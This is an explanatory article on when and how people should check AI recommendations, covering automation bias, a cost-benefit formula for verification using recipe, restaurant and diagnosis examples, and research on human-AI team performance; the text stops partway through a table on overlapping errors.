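# When and how people should check AI recommendations, from recipes to diagnoses

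## What it means to have the final say over an AI recommendation

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give advice on many questions, from which disease a patient has to what to cook and where to eat. In most of these uses a person decides what happens next, which researchers call AI-assisted decision-making. The hope is that the person and the AI will each catch some of the other's mistakes and do better together than either does alone, a result known as complementarity. This often fails to happen because people follow wrong advice and ignore right advice, so how they check the advice matters a good deal.

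Three invented cases show how much the stakes of AI recommendations can vary. Someone is making dessert for a guest with a nut allergy and asks a chatbot for a recipe. The chatbot, like ChatGPT, runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and answers in ordinary language. A doctor sees a patient with a painful, swollen calf, and a diagnostic model suggests a blood clot. Two friends want to eat out on Sunday evening, and an app suggests a Thai restaurant nearby. A mistake could kill someone in the first two cases but would only waste an evening in the third.

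### Recommendations and automated decisions

In each case the AI recommends an answer or an action, and a person is free to accept, change or reject it. The person makes the final judgement, a term that covers both the decision and the authority to make it. An automated decision takes effect without that step, as when a bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment and the customer finds out at the till. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly distinguishes taking an AI's advice, where the person keeps control and responsibility, from letting the AI carry out the task.

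A person with the final say must be free in practice to reject a recommendation, and institutions can erode that freedom without changing anyone's formal powers. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of NarxCare, a system that advises American doctors on prescribing. A doctor who departs from its recommendations risks a reputation as an overprescriber and, at worst, the loss of a licence. The paper also cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway because it lowered their own professional risk. These people formally have the final say, but rejecting a recommendation is so much riskier for them than accepting it that the recommendation starts to work like a decision.

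### Four arrangements

The person with the final say can form a judgment before or after seeing the AI's recommendation. In an advice-first arrangement, the person sees the recommendation and then decides. Nearly everyone uses chatbots this way. A cook, for example, reads the recipe and only then considers whether nuts are a problem. In a person-first arrangement, a doctor might write down a diagnosis, then see the model's suggestion and possibly revise the diagnosis.

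Under a veto arrangement, the AI acts unless somebody stops it. The restaurant app books the table, and the booking stands unless the friends cancel within ten minutes. Under an audit arrangement, the AI acts and a person later checks a sample of what it did, as when a hospital lets a model sort routine scans and a radiologist rereads one in fifty. The auditor can correct the system or switch it off, but too late to help most of the patients whose scans it has already sorted. Strictly speaking, the AI's output in both arrangements is a decision rather than a recommendation. This section includes them because organisations often describe them, too, as keeping a human in charge.

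The power to reject an AI recommendation is useful only if the person who holds it is paying attention. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a malfunction in the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Although the crew could have intervened at any time, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the person-first arrangement. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and only four used advice-first (some used both). Researchers favor person-first because they need the person's initial answer to tell whether the advice changed it. But cooks, patients and diners rarely write down an answer before they ask a chatbot, so the laboratory results may not fully apply to them.

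### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Whether somebody was right to accept a recommendation depends on whether the recommendation was right, and that can mean two different things.

Whether the restaurant is open on Sunday is a question of fact, as are whether the dessert contains nuts and whether the patient has a clot. The answers do not depend on what anyone wants. The friends can telephone the restaurant to find out, while the doctor may need a scan. Factual advice can therefore come with evidence to check it against, and people use that evidence when it is easy to get to. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online workers an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, along with the documents behind each verdict. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong.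 In an earlier experiment that they cite, participants had to click links to see the sources, and they opened any of them only 22 to 28% of the time.

"Will I like it?" is a question of preference, and the diner is the authority on it because only her own reaction makes the app's prediction right or wrong. The advice can still be worth having, since the app may predict her tastes rather well from past orders and people do misjudge what they will enjoy. But if one of the friends doesn't feel like Thai food tonight, that settles the matter, and she isn't undervaluing the app by rejecting its suggestion.

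Many recommendations depend on both facts and preferences. A recommendation to take a drug depends on how likely the drug is to work, which is a matter of fact, and on whether the relief is worth the side effects, which is for the patient to judge. The person who knows the preference does not always have the final say. For example, a cook chooses the dessert, even though only the guest knows whether she likes orange cake.

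### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

For questions of fact, two distinctions give four possible outcomes. Suppose the chatbot has described its recipe as nut-free and the app has listed the restaurant as open.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | *Appropriate reliance.* The dessert has no nuts, and the cook serves it. The patient has a clot, and the doctor treats it. The restaurant is open, and the friends go. | *Under-reliance.* The dessert has no nuts, but the cook throws the recipe away. The patient has a clot, but the doctor diagnoses a strain and sends her home. The restaurant is open, but the friends assume it is closed. |
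| **The advice is wrong** | *Over-reliance.* The recipe calls for praline paste, which contains hazelnuts, and the cook uses it. The patient has a torn muscle, and the doctor prescribes blood thinners. The restaurant is closed, and the friends find the door locked. | *Appropriate reliance.* The cook reads the label on the jar and leaves the praline out. The doctor orders a scan and finds the torn muscle. The friends ring first and go elsewhere. |

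Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Any departure from the recommendation is an override, whether or not the advice was right. Overriding wrong advice doesn't guarantee a right answer. A doctor who correctly rejects an AI's diagnosis of a clot in a patient's leg still has to find out what is wrong.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice *because one can tell them apart*. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100 and a person accepts everything it proposes. She gets the right answer 95 times and looks like an excellent decision-maker, but her check adds nothing because she lets all five errors through. A single outcome is not enough to tell whether someone has this ability. It shows only over many cases, including some that the AI gets wrong.

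Agreement is harder to classify. If the doctor already suspected a clot before the model suggested one, her acceptance doesn't show how she treats its advice. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers disagree about how to handle such cases. An older approach counts them as appropriate reliance, while one from 2023 includes only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. This is why many numerical measures built on the table need the person's first answer.

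People can rely on a system without trusting it, because reliance is what they do and trust is their attitude towards it. A doctor, for example, may distrust a model and still have to use it.

Over-reliance is also easier to notice than under-reliance. People find out they trusted a bad recommendation when the restaurant is closed or a guest gets sick. But when the friends wrongly reject a good restaurant, they eat somewhere else and never learn what they missed.

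### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own knowledge, and it leads to over-reliance. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on an automated suggestion that is wrong, as the cook does by adding the praline even though its ingredients are printed on the jar. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, the chatbot's recipe might call for a bar of chocolate without mentioning that some bars contain traces of nuts, so the cook never checks the wrapper. Since there was no advice to accept, this error fits the table only if silence counts as advice that all is well, which is how people tend to take it.

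The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, mainly by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist.

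*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separated the two errors. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for the other group. The participants were undergraduates at a computer, so their error rates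 are weak evidence of how often pilots or doctors would err. But the comparison shows that an aid can improve overall performance while causing errors that people would rarely make without it.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or neglecting automation that would have helped. They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

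Medicine took up the idea as hospitals adopted decision-support software. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research across several fields, focusing on health care. It found that most studies reported better overall performance with such software, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. A later experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%.

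One worry about LLMs is that their fluent, assured prose makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. There is firmer evidence that automation bias occurs with AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

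### Anchoring, complacency and reasonable deference

Anchoring is the pull that the first answer seen exerts on a later judgement, whether or not the answer comes from a machine and whether or not the person adopts it. Say a pathologist would put the share of tumour cells in an image at 30%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 45%. The AI's estimate has moved her halfway, though she hasn't accepted it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring and automation bias separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour-cell percentages alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's figure. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, wrong advice overturned an answer that the expert had earlier got right, which the researchers counted as automation bias. Across all the assisted estimates, the AI's figure weighed nearly as much in the final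 answer as the expert's own earlier one, which the researchers read as anchoring. Some researchers treat anchoring on machine advice as part of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards an independent adviser's answer is generally sensible, so the pull is a bias only where it exceeds what the advice deserves.

Complacency is too little monitoring. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, left the automation in charge and didn't notice that it had failed. Complacency overlaps heavily with automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that attention plays a central part in both. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, which resembles complacency, the person never consults the contrary evidence within reach, like a cook who doesn't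 turn the jar round to read the ingredients. In the strong form, the person consults the evidence and follows the machine anyway, like a cook who reads "hazelnuts" and decides that the chatbot must know better.

Reasonable deference to a better judge is not bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that following a system can be rational, particularly when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task whose results they cannot verify, or could verify only by taking unreasonably long. On their account, a person shows automation bias only if there was contrary evidence that someone with the right expertise could have recognised with proper effort. A person who has no such evidence, or whose workload leaves no time to look at it, may follow wrong advice without being biased. They contrast this with a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular earnings to be creditworthy and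 knows that the scoring system's data contain too few similar applicants, but still defers to its high-risk label.

It is hard to tell automation bias from sensible deference in real data. Jovchevski and colleagues present the pathology experiment as a close match for strong automation bias. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI figures that contradicted their own earlier answers. Of those changes, 29 were improvements and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But the experts had given their earlier answers two weeks before and may well have forgotten them. In some of the 38 cases, the expert probably looked at a difficult image, felt unsure, and went with a system they had reason to think was good. That could have been a sensible policy, even though the answer was wrong. To call it bias, one would need to know what evidence each expert had in view and how good the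 AI was on images of that kind.

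## Deciding whether a recommendation needs checking

Nobody can check everything an AI tells them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A person who looked them all up would soon lose whatever time the chatbot had saved. It makes more sense to check only when the likely benefit outweighs the time and effort. A short formula shows when that is. People rarely have exact numbers to put into it, but rough ones are often enough.

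### What a check is worth

Suppose a person often gets the same kind of advice and can either accept it every time or check it every time. Most of the time she will do the same thing either way, because the check confirms correct advice or misses an error. The choice matters when the check catches a real error, which saves her a loss, or misleads her into overriding correct advice, which causes one. Checking also takes time or money whatever the result.

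Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that the check catches the error and she puts it right, and *L* the loss she avoids by doing so. On average, then, a check saves p × d × L. The advice is right with a chance of 1 − p. Let *f* be the chance that she wrongly overrides right advice, *M* the loss when she does, and *c* the cost of the check itself. Subtracting the harm and the cost from the saving gives:

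value of a check = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c

If the result is above zero, the check is worth making. L, M and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes or money.

This reasoning is older than AI. In the 1970s Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should test for it or treat it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers have applied their method to tuberculosis. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses similar arithmetic to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The most similar recent work is *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which models a worker deciding how hard to check an AI's output. In this model, the value of checking is the chance of an AI error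 times the chance of detecting it times the value of correcting it, minus the effort required. The model has no term for f because its workers never mistake right output for wrong, but real reviewers do, and this matters a great deal.

### Two dinners

For the friends whose app suggested a Thai restaurant, we can take p from Pitenin (2026), *Invisible to the Machine*, which found 93 mentions of permanently closed venues among 12,439 AI recommendations in Bali (p = 0.0075). The other numbers are illustrative. A phone call takes one minute (c = 1) and detects 95% of closed restaurants (d = 0.95). The friends won't mistake an open restaurant for a closed one, so f = 0.

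If they would lose 45 minutes by finding the door locked, the call saves 0.0075 × 0.95 × 45 = 0.32 minutes on average. That is less than the minute it takes, so they should just go. If the restaurant is a long drive away and it is somebody's birthday, a locked door might be as bad as losing 180 minutes. The call then saves 1.28 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes, so it is worth making. The call breaks even at a loss of about 140 minutes.

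Whether to call also depends on what the friends want to know. Pitenin's figure covers only venues that had closed permanently, but the friends also care whether this one opens on Sundays. If one recommendation in 40 sent people to a restaurant that was closed for any reason, calling would be worthwhile even for the restaurant round the corner.

The same reasoning applies to the recipe, this time with all the numbers invented. Say the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time when it calls a dessert nut-free, and that reading the labels takes two minutes and catches 90% of these errors. If nobody at the table minds nuts, a stray hazelnut does no harm, so L is zero and the check wastes two minutes.

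Suppose the guest with the allergy is coming, and the cook would give up 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of her time to spare the guest a serious reaction. Checking the labels now saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 6,000 = 108 minutes. If she misreads a harmless label one time in 20 and spends 20 minutes making something else, that adds about a minute on average. Subtracting that minute and the two minutes of reading leaves a net saving of about 105 minutes. Even if the chatbot made this mistake only once in 1,000 recipes, she should read the labels.

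### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check is useless if the person would do the same thing whatever the result. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that medical tests are useful only if the result is likely to affect how doctors manage the patient. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that can verify a stored memory before acting on it. The agent should act even after a bad result if little is at stake, and hold back even after a good one if a great deal is at stake and the check is unreliable. Checking can help only between these two extremes.

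Higher stakes don't always call for more checking. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for tuberculosis in hospital patients with HIV, which researchers calculated from clinicians' choices in written cases. For a stable patient, a test is worth doing when the chance of tuberculosis is between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range is 0.08% to 23%. Above 23%, the doctor should start treatment without waiting for the test, because leaving the patient untreated would be too risky even after a negative result.

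The cook can similarly give up on the recipe and serve fruit. In the formal result, if acting on a mistake would be very harmful, even a perfectly reliable check is better than giving up only when the burden of checking is less than the burden of giving up multiplied by the chance that the advice is right. For example, if she needs half an hour to find out what is in an unlabelled jar, and fruit salad takes an extra 15 minutes, she should make the fruit salad.

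### When review makes things worse

Busy reviewers often face a simpler version of the problem. Suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad (L = M) and the check is free. Review then helps only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f, which rearranges to:

f < d·p / (1 − p)

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of them. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 900 correct recommendations, she loses 27 right answers, for a net gain of 13. If she overrides 6%, she loses 54, for a net loss of 14, which is worse than approving everything unread. She breaks even at 4.4%.

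A better AI makes this harder. If it errs in only 2% of cases and she still catches 40% of its errors, the two together will do worse than the AI alone if she overrides more than about one in 120 of its right answers. This is one way a person and an AI can fail to achieve complementarity, and trials that compare people alone, AI alone and both together can detect it.

The calculation also holds only if the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the earlier ones, and they may not be. Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 people false matches from commercial face-recognition systems. Stricter security settings let fewer false matches through, but people were worse at detecting those that remained, presumably because those pairs of faces looked most alike. If the reviewer's catch rate in the illustration also fell by half, to 20%,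 she could override only 0.4% of right answers before her checking added more errors than it removed.

When the two mistakes aren't equally bad, the permitted f is proportional to L/M. Which mistake is worse can depend on what the AI recommends. Suppose a doctor uses a model to help diagnose a swollen calf. If she wrongly overrides a diagnosis of a strain, the patient has an unnecessary scan, but if she wrongly overrides a diagnosis of a clot, the clot goes untreated. She should therefore be much quicker to override a diagnosis of a strain than one of a clot.

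Closer checking can catch few extra errors while raising many more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of work in which half the items were flawed. Giving the reviewers a detailed record of how the work was done cut the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound items they wrongly flagged from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, that means 7 more errors caught and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worth using only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Real work usually contains fewer errors. If only 100 of the 1,000 items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a miss would have to do 135 times as much harm.

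### What people need to know and often don't

To use the formula, a person needs an error rate for the kind of question she is asking, not one figure for the whole chatbot. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the AI start-up Oumi on 4,326 factual searches. Google's AI summaries were right 85% of the time before an upgrade and 91% after it, though Google disputes the study. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* describes a July 2026 test of widely used models on 121 British personal finance questions. The models were right 54% of the time on simple questions and only 12% on hard ones. The firm that commissioned the test sells tools to financial advisers, and the grading was strict, since an answer failed if it left out any essential figure or warning. Even so, the error rate p seems to range from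 under 1% to well over 50% depending on the question.

Facts that change are a particular risk. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots were usually right, but in mid-September one of them still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. In both this test and the one on money, wrong answers came in the same confident tone as right ones, so tone does not help in estimating p.

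The usual notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't indicate how likely a mistake is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the experiments and found that such general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though there is less evidence on them.

A person also needs a source that doesn't share the AI's mistakes. Calling the restaurant works because its staff know whether it is open. Another website may not help. Pitenin found that chatbots almost never invented venues, but they relied on reviews and lists that stay online after a place closes. A diner who reads the same lists will make the same mistake.

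Asking a second AI has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of tests, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance on a question with four options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Taking a vote doesn't fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

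A study by Yazan and colleagues seems to point the other way. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, while ordinary web searches made no detectable difference. But the benefit of a second AI appeared when the chatbot had been right, and the effect was too small to detect when it had been wrong. In the formula's terms, a second AI seems to lower f by reassuring people about right answers, with little sign that it raises d. Web searches were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so a search could easily confirm it.

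Links under an answer make checking easier, but only if they lead to the evidence. The Decoder reports that in the Oumi test, 56% of the correct answers after the upgrade had linked sources that didn't support them well enough to verify them, up from 37% before. Someone who follows such a link and doesn't find enough support may reject a correct answer.

Finally, people need to find out when the advice was wrong, or they can't learn what p is. The friends find out within the hour if they arrive at a locked door. But one of the chatbots in the money test told a prospective student that her loan repayments would stop once she left Britain for good, and somebody who believed that might not discover the mistake for years. Because such advice looks good until the mistake is discovered, a person who mostly gets advice of this sort will come to think the AI is more reliable than it is.

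Without a good idea of p, people may check out of habit. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 participants consulted a non-AI source on all six questions and 63 never did. Only a ten-pence bonus depended on each answer, so those 63 may have reasonably decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. But hardly anything about the particular question seemed to affect whether people checked.

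### Harm that is permanent, falls on others or repeats

If a person can undo a decision, L is only what it takes to undo it, and trying the advice may be the easiest way to check it. For example, a cook can taste a sauce before she serves it. Permanent harm is different because it is large and the feedback comes too late to use. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that someone could not recover from, so it is reasonable to do more to avoid such a loss than the formula suggests.

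Many decisions are reversible at first but not later. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* reports on three hikers who used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. According to the county sheriff, it advised them to bring much less food and water than they needed. They reached the summit at seven in the evening, tried to come down in the dark and spent the night in a canyon before rescuers got them out. It is unclear how much of this was the chatbot's fault, but the hikers could have checked the packing list in minutes at home, while they could still change what they brought.

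When errors harm someone else, the person who does the checking isn't the one who benefits from it. Suppose a clerk can spend five minutes checking an AI-drafted letter. The draft contains a serious error 2% of the time, and she would catch half of these. An undetected error takes her two hours to fix and takes up 20 hours of the customer's time. On average, the check saves her only 1.2 minutes, so it isn't worth her time. Counting the customer's time as well, it saves 13.2 minutes, so the check is worthwhile overall. Huang and colleagues show that workers can skip checks in this way without being lazy or biased, by weighing the effort of checking against their own benefit. They also find that a small difference in how well someone checks can move them from checking carefully to not checking at all.

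A check that isn't worthwhile for one user can be worthwhile for an organization that serves many. The friends' one-minute call to the nearby restaurant saved them only 0.32 minutes, so it wasn't worth making. But if the app sends 200 groups to the same restaurant, one call by the company that runs it saves them a total of about 64 minutes. Similarly, a hospital that uses one model for thousands of patients can justify testing it far more thoroughly than any one doctor can justify testing a single suggestion.

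### Can anyone estimate these numbers?

An obvious objection is that this is false precision. Nobody knows the value of p for their own question, and some losses can't be measured. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the example of a woman with a high genetic risk of breast cancer considering having both breasts removed. The psychological and social harm of that surgery would be hard to express as a number.

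But people weigh these things anyway. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians facing an uncertain diagnosis usually balance harm against benefit by intuition, so the alternative to rough numbers is often a gut feeling about the same quantities, which may be worse. De Rooij and colleagues describe two studies that asked health workers how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. The typical answers were 52.5% in Rwanda and 25% in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. When researchers calculated the threshold from the workers' own estimates of the harms, they got 2.8% and 2.9%. Published figures gave 2.7% and 5.9%. The workers apparently estimated the individual harms reasonably well but combined them poorly in their heads.

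The doctors aren't necessarily wrong, because the simplest calculation leaves out regret. Many clinicians feel worse about killing a patient with an unnecessary drug than about letting one die untreated. Adding cost and regret raised the Rwandan figure to 11.9%, which is still far below 52.5%, so values probably explain only part of the gap.

The better reply to the objection is that most cases aren't close. The table adds a trivia question and a question about pension tax to the earlier dinner examples. The numbers are invented, except for the restaurant's p and the trivia question's p, which matches the Oumi test.

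| Recommendation | Average saving (p·d·L), in minutes | Cost, in minutes | Worth checking? | Error in the estimated saving that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answer to settle an argument (p = 0.09, d = 0.9, L = 1) | 0.08 | 2 | No | 25 times too low |
| Nearby restaurant | 0.32 | 1 | No | 3 times too low |
| Restaurant after a long drive | 1.28 | 1 | Just | 1.3 times too high |
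| Pension tax (p = 0.5, d = 0.8, L = 600) | 240 | 60 | Yes | 4 times too high |
| "Nut-free" dessert for an allergic guest | 108 | 3, including wrong overrides | Yes | 36 times too high |

For the trivia question and the allergic guest, even a very bad guess gives the right answer about whether to check. The decision is less clear for the restaurants, but the friends lose only about a minute on average if they choose wrongly, so they needn't agonise over it.

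The objection holds in two kinds of case. One is a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, where p might be one in 1,000 or one in a million, and whether to check depends on which. The other is professional review of an accurate AI, where overriding 6% of its right answers instead of 3% can make a useful reviewer harmful. Reviewers can't sense that difference as they work, so someone has to count how many right answers they override.

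### Questions to ask before checking

1. Would any result of the check change the decision? If not, skip it.
2. If the advice is wrong, how bad is it, who gets hurt, and can anyone undo it? If the worst outcome is a wasted evening, a quick check at most will do.
3. Is there a safe alternative that costs less than the check? If so, take it.
4. How often is the AI wrong on this kind of question? Assume the rate is high for facts that change, for rules with many exceptions, and wherever mistakes would take a long time to show.
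5. What source could reveal the mistake without relying on the same information as the AI, and how long would it take to consult?
6. If that source disagrees with the AI, which of them is more likely to be right?
7. Will other people get the same advice? If so, somebody should check it once on behalf of them all.

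## Deciding whether the person or the AI should have the last word

When a person and an AI disagree, the usual rule is that the person's answer stands. Whether it should depends partly on which of them is right more often, and partly on whether they make the same mistakes, because the less accurate one is still useful if it catches errors the other misses. Some decisions belong to a person no matter how accurate the AI is.

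### People alone, AI alone and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

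Hedges' g puts results from different tests on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Imagine a test on which the better judge averages 70 points and the standard deviation is 10. A g of −0.23 means that the combination of person and AI would average 67.7. The interval runs from 66.1 to 69.3, so the loss is probably real but might be tiny. The combination did a good deal better than people alone (g = 0.64, or 6.4 points on the imaginary test). So AI advice helped people, but the better judge alone would have scored higher still.

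The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 69%.

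Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. She starts from her own level of skill, and the advice moves her part of the way towards the AI's answers. If she was already better than the AI, useful advice makes the pair better than either alone. If the AI was better, she has to accept nearly all of its right answers just to match it. Because people almost always had the last word, the experiments are poor evidence about what happens when a person gives advice and the AI decides.

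The kind of task mattered too. The losses came from decisions, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be chance, since it is based on only 34 results. For the cook, this suggests that working out a recipe with a chatbot is more promising than asking it to decide whether the recipe is safe for her guest.

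These experiments are old. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023 and may now be better than people at many tasks where people were then the better judges. If the pattern still holds, giving people the last word on those tasks now worsens results instead of improving them.

The pattern may not be fixed, however. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis to see how much chance participants had to learn. In a typical study, people did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any feedback of that kind. Where people got feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better judge alone (g = 0.12), and where they didn't, it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither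 figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also explained its answers, with a gain when people got feedback (g = 0.3, still uncertain) and a clear loss when they didn't (g = −0.31).

The evidence is tentative, as Berger and colleagues say. No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, and only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. Still, the meta-analysis mostly measured people who were new to the AI, while a radiologist may work with the same system for years.

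### What the medical reviews add

Reviews in medicine have found broadly similar results. Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that the teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the decision to the other.

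Most of that research can't settle how doctors should work with LLMs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. In the only two they could pool on accuracy, clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the LLM helped. On combined scores for diagnosis and management, also from two studies, the LLM added about five points, but the likely result of a new study ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. LLMs improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26 to 36%.

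A later trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult written cases of kidney disease. Clinicians working without AI listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, and clinicians with AI suggestions did so in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%, so the suggestions closed only about half of the gap between unassisted clinicians and the model.

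Results like these have led some people to argue for removing doctors from some decisions. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a *JAMA* essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse. They cite both the Vaccaro meta-analysis and the 52-study review, and they expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest in that happening. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

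Their evidence shows only that reviewers who can freely override an AI that outperforms them tend, on average, to lower its score. The break-even condition for review predicts this when reviewers override too many right answers. The evidence doesn't show that the doctor has nothing to contribute, because that depends on which cases the doctor and the AI each get wrong.

### Why overlapping errors matter

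Suppose an AI and a doctor each judge whether the same 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI is wrong about 100 and the doctor about 200. If only accuracy matters and only one of the two can judge, the AI should. The invented figures below show what the doctor could add, depending on how much her errors overlap with the AI's.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
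| Both wrong | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 180 | 140 | 100 |
| Cases where they disagree | 260 | 180 | 100 |
| Fewest errors the pair could make | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 69% | 78% | 100% |

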